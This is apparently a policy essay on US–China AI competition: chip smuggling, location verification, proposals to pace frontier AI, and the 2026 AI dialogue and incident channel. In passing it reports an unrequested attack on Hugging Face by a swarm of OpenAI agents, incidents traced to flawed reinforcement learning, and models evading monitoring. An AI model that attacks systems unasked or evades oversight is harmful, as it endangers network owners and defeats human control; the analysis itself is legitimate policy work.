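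The next case came from Chinese business records. In November Bloomberg saw financing documents for a deal, signed in August, in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers in the western city of Qingyang. The servers contained B300s, another chip in the Blackwell line. Their owner, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a distributor of DJI drones, had bought them from a company that mostly sells alcoholic drinks. The documents don't show where that company got them. The deal got into the records because the owner used the servers and the Moonshot contract as security for a bank loan.

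Moonshot says the documents are inaccurate and that it has no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Bloomberg couldn't establish whether anyone had a US license, and Nvidia said the companies involved were not its customers.

The loan records, like the commercial satellite images of the missile silos, let outsiders see something Beijing hadn't declared. But they showed only 32 servers, or 256 chips at the usual eight per server, which is less than 2 percent of the 15,000 in the example. If China declared site totals or serial numbers, investigators could find many such deals at once instead of waiting for a borrower to pledge smuggled servers to a bank. American intelligence and business records therefore make a Chinese declaration less valuable to Washington, but they don't replace it.

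### Making the chip report its own location

Washington could also learn where chips are without relying on Beijing. The best-known methods of location verification use communication delay to work out roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of the round trip.

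| Location of the chip | Distance from a server in Singapore | Fastest possible reply by fiber |
|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | about 25 km | 0.25 milliseconds |
| Kuala Lumpur | about 310 km | 3 milliseconds |
| Jakarta | about 900 km | 9 milliseconds |
| Shenzhen | about 2,600 km | 26 milliseconds |
| Beijing | about 4,500 km | 45 milliseconds |

A chip that answers a server in 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers away over fiber, or 750 kilometers over a microwave link, which is half as fast again. If China is farther from the server than that, the chip can't be there. Real networks are slower because cables bend and equipment adds delay, so the method is usually precise to within a few hundred kilometers. It can distinguish Malaysia from China, but it would struggle to distinguish northern Vietnam from southern China. Timing replies to several servers narrows the area.

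A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a location check but can't make it arrive faster than light allows. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, unless someone has extracted its secret key and is answering from Singapore for a chip in Beijing. A slow reply may mean that the chip is in Shenzhen or that the network in Kuala Lumpur is busy. An enforcement system would have to treat every chip that fails to prove its location as suspicious, including chips in secure data centers that don't connect to the internet.

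Location verification doesn't show who is using a chip, so Moonshot could have rented chips in Indonesia for years and all of them would have passed the location check.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to reveal illegal diversion. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and negotiators are now considering it for the annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

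The Chip Security Act may turn out weaker than its title suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, points out that location signals are only one of about four options the Commerce Department could choose. Another is "periodic" audits of the buyer's site. These needn't be unannounced, so a buyer who had moved the chips elsewhere could bring them back in time for the visit.

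The chip industry has resisted the tracking requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment.

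China objected to tracking features in AI chips before Congress had passed a law requiring them. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to have tracking features, and said American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later it published a longer statement that also rejected kill switches, arguing that hackers could exploit them.

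The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and it acted about two weeks after Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales, so it may have wanted to steer Chinese buyers toward domestic chips. The concern still has some basis. A chip that responds to an American server would give Washington a continuous record of its location, which no arms treaty has done for missiles. A chip that can sign a location message can't necessarily shut itself down, but a Chinese buyer would find it hard to confirm that the maker hadn't added that ability. In 2025, Nvidia could truthfully deny having a backdoor and also tell Foster that it could build a tracker.

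### What could an agreement hide?

An AI agreement wouldn't need to give Washington everything in the example. Negotiators could choose how much detail China reports.

| What Washington receives | What its investigators could do with it |
|---|---|
| Whether China is under an agreed limit | Almost nothing |
| A national total | Estimate the scale of smuggling |
| Totals by site | Choose which owners and suppliers to investigate |
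| Serial numbers | Trace each American chip to its first buyer |

The first option reveals the least, but somebody would still have to count the chips. A neutral body could hold the serial numbers and tell both governments only whether China was within the limit. China would have reason to be wary, because UN inspectors in Iraq also promised to keep their findings from their own governments, but American targeters evidently obtained some of those findings. The body would need its own staff and equipment, and it would have to deny American agencies access to its raw data.

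Negotiators could also bar the use of declared information in enforcement, but a breach would be hard to prove. If Washington sanctioned the distributor behind site D six months after the declaration, China couldn't tell whether Washington had used the list or had already been watching the distributor for two years. Washington wouldn't want to reveal its sources to prove its innocence.

American prosecutors face the same problem when a witness testifies under immunity, because they must show that their evidence didn't come from the testimony. Before Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra scandal, testified to Congress in 1987, prosecutors sealed the evidence they already had. An appeals court still set aside his convictions in 1990 because the testimony might have influenced other witnesses. Washington could similarly give a neutral body a sealed list of the smuggling cases it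 was already pursuing. If it later acted on a case missing from the list, it would have to explain how it found that case. The list would make it riskier to use China's disclosures for enforcement, but only if Washington accepted a penalty for doing so.

Chinese officials would also ask how long the promise would last. Washington announced worldwide chip rules in January 2025 and dropped them in May. It restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed sales again in July. It loosened its rules on a better chip in January 2026 and tightened them on overseas data centers in November. Even if a president wanted to honor the promise, Congress might not. If American policy then turned hostile, China couldn't take back the serial numbers it had disclosed.

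Domestic chips make the danger smaller over time. Chips that China designs and makes itself need no American license, and no one can cut off their supply by finding a distributor in Singapore. But American controls can still affect them. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that in May 2025 Washington issued guidance applying a rule called General Prohibition 10 to Chinese advanced chips. The rule forbids people to deal in goods that they know are connected to an export violation, and Washington's theory was that many Chinese chips probably are. A declaration could support that theory if it listed more domestic chips than China's factories could plausibly make, because investigators would suspect that a foreign factory had made some of them for a front company. In a similar case, part of a Huawei processor turned out in 2024 to have come from TSMC,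 the Taiwanese chipmaker, through another Chinese customer.

### Could disclosure buy relief?

Washington can't seize chips inside China, which limits the damage from disclosure. The 15,000 would go on working, and China would lose mainly the routes that brought them in. If they arrived at 5,000 a year and serial numbers helped American investigators close half of the routes, China would lose 2,500 chips a year, or 2.5 percent of its declared stock. If Washington licensed 10,000 chips a year in return, China would gain a net 7,500 a year.

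The United States already traded chips for information in January 2026, when it eased its review of licenses for Nvidia's H200 with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule requires applicants to list remote users in China, describe how the buyer screens its customers, and have an independent laboratory test every shipment. They must also show that the chips' total processing performance won't exceed half of what goes to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. An agreement could extend this exchange to governments by offering more licenses to a country that lets a neutral body count its chips, and an amnesty for the smuggled chips it declares.

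Chinese companies would probably like such a deal. The Qingyang servers rented for about $2 million each, which Bloomberg put at roughly 350 percent above the going US rate. Whoever was paying, whether Moonshot or someone else, therefore had a strong reason to prefer a legal supply. American politics is a bigger obstacle, since Congress is considering stricter controls.

Beijing may not want the deal either. Moonshot reportedly got around both Chinese import controls and American export controls to obtain its Blackwell chips (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). A government that restricts Nvidia chips to build up its own industry won't concede much to get more of them. Beijing would much rather have looser export controls on the machines that make advanced chips, but those would let China build the chips itself, so Washington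 would have little reason to offer them.

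## Would limits on AI development preserve the US lead?

Export controls hold back only China, but in the autumn of 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies called for limits that would slow their own companies and perhaps Chinese ones later. If the claim that limits lock in the leader's advantage is right, China should distrust these limits, because it would be behind when they took effect.

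### What Chinese officials object to

Chinese officials have mostly objected to "non-proliferation" in AI, meaning rules that keep the best chips and models away from countries that don't have them. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, opposed exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and in 2026 the commerce ministry complained about a "computing power monopoly." Zhou Enlai made a similar complaint about the 1963 test ban.

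A cap on the capability of everyone's models is a different proposal, and China's view of it is harder to establish. Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, but they name no official. They also quote George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, who does not speak for Beijing but says China sees Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem, because the United States hopes to widen the gap.

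Other Chinese figures favor common rules. In Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and other Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues in proposing "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. In Shenzhen that November, he urged China and the United States to work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

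Xi's proposals place few restrictions on China, since shared standards don't cap anyone's abilities. China likewise joined the nuclear agreements that did not limit the size of its arsenal. The scientists' red line would restrict more, because it would stop both the leader and the follower from doing something useful.

Some Americans treat the Chinese objection as a constraint on any deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein predict that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling", presumably by cutting off more of China's compute. Even a deal that locked in the gap could then be better for China than no deal. But the threat may be weaker than it looks in Washington, given Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia chips.

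### Levels and months

The effect depends on how negotiators write the limit, as it does with caps on warheads. Suppose the best American model is at level 10 and the best Chinese one at level 8, and each country gains a level every two months. China is then two levels, or four months, behind.

| Rule | United States after 8 months | China after 8 months | China's delay in reaching an American level |
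|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 14 | 12 | 4 months |
| Neither may pass level 12 | 12 | 12 | None, once both are at 12 |
| Both stop at present levels | 10 | 8 | China never reaches level 10 |
| Both go at half speed | 12 | 10 | 8 months |
| Only the United States goes at half speed | 12 | 12 | None by month 8, after which China leads |

The freeze preserves the US lead, as the lock-in claim predicts, while the ceiling lets China catch up. Half speed keeps the gap at two levels but doubles the time China takes to reach each level after the United States does. If a model at level 11 could break into military networks, the United States would have that ability to itself for eight months instead of four. Both countries would also have longer to repair their networks before anyone had such a model, so China might still accept the rule.

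A quota on chips limits the computing power available for AI but doesn't directly limit the capabilities of the resulting systems. If the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 20, and neither may add more, the United States keeps its five-to-one advantage in compute for as long as the quota lasts. A quota of 100 units each would let China catch up in hardware. Negotiators would also have to decide which country's quota covers the chips that the Chinese company Moonshot rents abroad.

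Neither quota would stop progress. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that more efficient use of compute appears to be a large part of the recent speed-up in AI research. Under the first quota, both countries would keep finding better methods, but American researchers could run about five times as many experiments.

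### Amodei's plan

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. Anthropic's Dario Amodei came to support the idea during the year. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* that in January he had thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped.

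In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

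The September essay proposed three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself at once only to the first step, which lets outsiders check a company but doesn't slow it.

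Amodei wanted to buy time without giving up the American lead. He wrote that if China led, projects tied to the Communist Party could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

That rule allows much less time than Amodei hoped for. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But the best public Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. If American companies worked at half speed and Chinese companies didn't, the lead would be gone in 14 months, and the most advanced models would have been delayed by only seven months. To get a year or two, the United States would need a longer lead or China's agreement to slow down too.

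Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the United States should seek to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic expressed hope that restricting Chinese laboratories' access to compute and disrupting distillation would give democracies a "commanding lead" by 2028. Amodei had given a reason for wanting a lead in February 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing, so almost nothing would hold them back.

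The slowdown in this plan would use up the American lead, while the chip controls would extend it. A Chinese official could reasonably object to the combination even if Amodei's fear of accidents is sincere, because the claim that the plan would lock in the US lead concerns its effects rather than his motives. The official could also question the assumption that China would be more reckless than the United States. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", but his main example of an AI system out of control is American, and he acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

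Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what the lead is supposed to be in. A country could be ahead in mathematics and behind in robots, or lose its advantage with the next model release. Drones need factories, minerals and trained units as well as AI.

A limit can also favor whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Karpf is willing to grant that the executive's concern is genuine, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

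The November essay outlined legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of AI development. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Anthropic already has a 14-day version of this wait, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026).

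If American companies waited 90 days with each new generation of models, Chinese companies didn't wait, and the wait held up all other work, a seven-month lead would last a little over two generations. The actual loss would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait would use up less than a tenth of the seven-month lead each time.

### A ceiling measured by perplexity

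In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to the ceiling in the example. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

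They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 2, the next token is on average as uncertain to the model as a coin toss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure earlier that month. He expected "transformative" new abilities once the logarithm of perplexity fell to between 0.68 and 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if he was using natural logarithms. Developers would agree not to go below a set perplexity until, for example, someone had found a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

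The rule for lifting such a ceiling matters as much as its height. For example, the ceiling might be at level 12, and American companies might show adequate safeguards after six months and Chinese companies after 14 months.

| Who may pass level 12 | United States after 14 months | China after 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| Each country, once its own companies qualify | 16 | 12 |
| Everyone, once anyone qualifies | 16 | 15 |

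The first version doubles the original gap and the second halves it. The second would be safe only if American companies shared their safeguards and Chinese companies used them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's article, Downes (2026) more dismissively called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

Comparing companies by perplexity is also hard. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training*, notes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict the same article equally well, with a total error of 900. If one company splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their average errors per token are 0.69 and 0.50, and only the second appears to have passed the limit. Governments could score models per character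 on an agreed text, but they would have to agree on its language. A model trained mainly on Chinese would do worse on English and seem further from the limit than it is.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks.

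The measure covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity), but Kaplan gives them overall ability scores of 127 and 142.5, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 compared with 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

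A company could also easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on the first stage of training would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable finished models are, how well they evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

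For China, the first drawback means that two countries at the same ceiling could still be far apart in capability. The United States could spend its extra compute on reinforcement learning, but China could narrow the gap by distilling American models, so it isn't clear who would gain.

Chinese models would be easier to check. Anyone can measure the perplexity of an open-weight model if its maker also releases the version from before reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't do this with a closed American model, so they have to trust the company or its evaluators. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, though he acknowledged that doing so gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

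### "A gift to China"

Many Americans worry that limits on AI development would help China, the opposite of Beijing's concern. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) expresses this worry in its headline and sides with President Trump, who was posting about winning the AI race that week. In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he agreed that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting doesn't mention any specific safety mechanism.

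Leavy's complaint is right about a slowdown that only American companies observe, but wrong about a freeze on both sides. It is also wrong about both sides slowing to half speed, because that would lengthen China's delay. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the two governments to discuss the subject directly.

Trump's refusal is some evidence against the lock-in claim. If common limits clearly protected the American lead, a president who wanted to win should have been the first to propose them. Trump may expect the United States to pull further ahead without limits, in which case some limits would help China. He may also dislike regulation, or doubt that anyone could verify Chinese compliance.

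### Secret models, cheating and faster research

A limit that covered only public models would favor the United States far more than the first table suggests. If a company had a secret model at level 12, a freeze based on public levels would lock in a real gap of four levels instead of two. A ceiling on releases would let the company keep training above it. China would therefore need the limit to cover models that companies use only internally, and would need someone it trusted to check compliance. Amodei's embedded evaluators are a start, but American evaluators reporting on American companies wouldn't satisfy Beijing.

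Keeping models private also prevents distillation. If Chinese companies then needed three months for each level instead of two, while American companies kept their speed, the US lead would double to four levels after a year without any limit on training.

Cheating favors whoever has more compute. If an American company with 100 units secretly used 10 of them for forbidden work, that would be half the total of a Chinese competitor with 20. But the American company's employees would be more likely to report it than the Chinese company's. A ceiling also makes cheating more tempting than a freeze does, because once both countries are level, a small secret advance is enough to lead.

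The largest change would come from AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose a model at level 12 doubles the rate of AI progress in the country that has it. Without limits, the United States reaches level 12 after four months and then gains a level every month, so it is at level 16 when China reaches 12. China is still four months behind, but the gap has grown from two levels to four.

A ceiling at 12 would prevent this, as would a strict version of the red line that Yao and the other scientists proposed. Such limits would help the weaker side most and would be hardest for the leader to accept, but they might be safer for the leader too. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or attack American interests if it thought American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage.

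Faster research would also undermine the Chinese military textbook's advice to build first and negotiate later. That advice works only if the weaker side catches up in the meantime. In this example, China would stay two levels behind if it accepted a freeze today and four behind if it waited eight months.

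## Do the US–China AI talks and incident channel favor the United States?

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to much less than the AI companies' leaders proposed. In 2026 the two governments began official talks about AI risks and promised to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. These confidence-building measures leave each country free to develop its models, so the lock-in claim hardly applies. The measures could still expose China's weaknesses or make risk-taking safer for the United States.

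### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi discussed official AI talks in Beijing in mid-May. During that summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced plans for a safety protocol and said the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). His remark would confirm any suspicion in Beijing that Washington likes to negotiate from strength.

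The talks opened in New York on September 20 as part of trade consultations between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent said afterward that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security.

Five days later Xi ended a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results. People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The White House statement, quoted in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), had almost the same wording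 on AI but used "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence".

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Nobody has publicly defined the phrase. The Chinese account, in Yicai's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), omits it but reports that Xi called for more communication about AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

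Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had also agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. An AI system that picks targets on its own during a battle already under way would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The agreement would go further than the one President Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account contains only Xi's general remark about human control, so the details depend on Bessent's word.

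It isn't clear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On November 10 Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange pre-release testing methods for advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Five days after the summit, Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). No separate session or list of results is publicly known. The two governments may have counted the leaders' meeting as the November exchange. If so, the exchange's known results are an undefined phrase and an agreement that only one side has described.

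### What each side has to disclose

| Measure | Limits on AI | Required disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | None | Whatever officials choose to tell |
| Exchange of testing methods (expected) | None | How a country tests its models |
| Incident channel | None | That a serious incident has happened |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Unknown | Unknown |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Some, on military use | None known |

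No public statement mentions inspections or declarations of compute, so Washington won't get lists of chips that would help it enforce export controls. The military agreement seems to depend entirely on trust, because an outsider who sees a missile launch can't tell whether a person approved it.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the summit that nobody had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government had defined a serious incident.

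The dispute over the definition is partly about power. Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu, identifies the main disagreement as being over who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. According to Wang, China insists on reciprocity so that Washington can't set the threshold alone. China had a similar objection in the test ban talks to accusations based on American satellites, although in the incident channel each side would mainly report its own accidents. If each government sets its own threshold, the one with more to hide can set it higher to avoid reporting.

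Companies run most of the systems that might go wrong, and their governments may learn of an accident late. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that the channel has no role for the private sector. Unless American and Chinese companies have to report incidents to their own governments quickly, officials running the channel will have little to pass on.

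### An AI mistake about a Chinese ship

Wang's essay also describes a CNN report of September 18 about an AI error that nearly caused a military incident. During the conflict with Iran in the spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN had four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it didn't know about the case.

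The story resembles the Yinhe search of 1993, when American intelligence was also wrong about a Chinese ship and Iran. Wang points out that the New York talks began two days after CNN published the story. But the story can't have caused the talks, because the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the plan for them in July. The story may have made the channel more urgent, but neither government has publicly connected the two.

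The new channel might not cover a case like this. Bessent has described it as a way to warn about serious incidents involving a country's own models. In the ship case, the chatbot produced a bad report and people believed it, but no one lost control of the model. A duty to report only runaway models would leave out the AI error that China had most reason to fear. A broader duty would require the US military to admit intelligence mistakes. The planned memorandum on military crisis communication might suit such cases better.

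The case also suggests that human involvement alone is not enough, because a human analyst was involved from the start and the operation went ahead until another analyst checked the evidence.

### What Washington could learn

Some Americans favor the talks for the reason the exposure claim predicts. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She said in July that talking to Chinese officials gives the United States "visibility" into where China is going with AI, including its successes and failures. She warned that a country that stayed away would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

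Her remark is good evidence of a motive, and Chinese officials have good reason to take it seriously. But she had left the embassy long before, and she was speaking at an Asia Society event in San Francisco, where anyone defending talks with a rival would naturally explain how they help America. She also didn't say that the talks had revealed any particular weakness.

The talks give Washington much less information than an inspection would. Chinese officials decide what to discuss, as Chinese weapons scientists decided what to show American visitors in the 1990s. American testers can already examine China's open-weight models, but testing doesn't reveal how Chinese officials judge the danger, whether ministries disagree, or which accidents companies have kept quiet. Knowing this would help Washington predict Chinese policy, and possibly influence it, but wouldn't identify targets for an attack.

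An incident alert could reveal more than the talks. Suppose a Chinese company lost control of a model running on smuggled Nvidia chips. A full report would name the company and the data center, which American export control investigators would want to know. The company would have a reason to hide the accident from its own government, and Beijing would have a reason to hide it from Washington. The two governments could reduce this problem by limiting alerts to what the recipient needs to defend itself, such as which networks are at risk, when the attack began and how to recognize it.

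### What Beijing could learn

Most of the publicly known serious incidents involved American models, including the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents. China would therefore probably receive more warnings than it sent. The public record may exaggerate the difference, because American companies and testers publish many of their failures and Chinese companies may publish fewer.

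For example, suppose American models cause 10 serious incidents in a year and Chinese models cause four.

| Source of the incident | Total | Public within weeks anyway | Secret without the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| American models | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Chinese models | 4 | 1 | 3 |

If both governments reported everything, Beijing would get 10 warnings and Washington four. Washington would learn of three incidents it would otherwise have missed, while Beijing would learn of two and hear about another eight sooner. Early warning matters a great deal when an AI agent is moving through computer networks, so on these numbers China would gain more protection. The United States would gain slightly more information useful to an intelligence agency. If China reported only one of its four incidents, and it was the one that would have become public anyway, nearly all the benefit would go to China.

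China could also gain from an exchange of testing methods. American companies build the strongest models, so their testers usually see a new dangerous ability first. Chinese testers could use the same methods when their own models reached that level some months later. The United States has less to learn about the most advanced abilities but would still benefit if Chinese companies caught a dangerous model before releasing it for anyone to download. Sharing the exact test questions would be riskier, because companies could train their models to pass them.

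Trump may have drawn a similar distinction between warnings and limits. In September he and Xi agreed on the alert system, which would tell Beijing about accidents. Trump said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and such guardrails might slow American companies. Two months later he agreed to "minimum guardrails", so the lack of a definition for that term matters to the United States at least as much as to China.

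### Would warnings encourage risk-taking?

If the safer-operations claim holds for AI, Americans will take more chances with risky systems when Washington can quickly explain an accident to Beijing.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that American AI agents accidentally break into important Chinese networks, and that Beijing would mistake one in five such break-ins for a deliberate attack. The chance of a crisis is then 0.2 percent a year. If a prompt warning reduced the mistakes to one in 20, the chance would fall to 0.05 percent. It would return to 0.2 percent only if Americans took four times the risk of a break-in, but China would then face four times as many break-ins.

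American AI companies probably wouldn't respond that strongly. The US government orders surveillance flights and can weigh the danger of a crisis with China each time, whereas a company releasing an AI agent thinks mostly about customers, competitors and liability at home. Few executives are likely holding back a product because Beijing might misread an accident, so a better hotline wouldn't give companies much more reason to release their products.

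Government hacking fits the claim better. A state caught using AI agents to break into Chinese networks could report that the agents had escaped, and after the Hugging Face attack that excuse would be believable. The United States would have more use for the excuse now, since its best models are much better at hacking than China's. But Bessent says hackers are already using Chinese models in attacks, so China could make the same excuse. The agreement could make the excuse less useful by requiring the reporting government to stop the intrusion within hours and hand over technical records. A government that reported the same "accident" several times would also lose credibility.

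There is no public evidence that either government has used the channel, much less abused it. The record on encounter rules adds little support for the claim, because the evidence there was weak.

Rules for military encounters near the Chinese coast mainly protect American crews, but a warning about a runaway AI agent protects whoever owns the network under attack. If an American agent has reached China, that owner will often be Chinese. Beijing has refused American calls before. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China loses little by ignoring an apology, but ignoring an alert about an AI agent could leave its hospitals or power companies open to attack for hours longer.

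### Why Chinese scholars support the channel

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, told Lim and Kok that the channel doesn't require the two countries to establish strategic trust first. He sees it as an acknowledgment of vulnerabilities they already share. Named contacts, emergency procedures and agreed categories of incident would help them clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, especially when the danger is miscalculation.

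Zhou and Lu argued in 2012 and 2013 that trust should come before military disclosure. Sun's position is close to the opposite. The difference makes sense, because a weak state becomes easier to attack if it tells a rival where its missiles are, but gets help containing a runaway AI program if it reports one. George Chen repeated the older view when he told Lim and Kok that substance will come only after the two sides build mutual trust. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, also sees the talks favorably. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggests an effort to make stability more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

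The Chinese government has been less enthusiastic about the channel's design. On September 28 a foreign reporter asked whether the channel reflected the American approach, which focuses narrowly on safety and alerts, more than China's broader plans for governing AI. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main forum and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He didn't say that the arrangement favored Washington.

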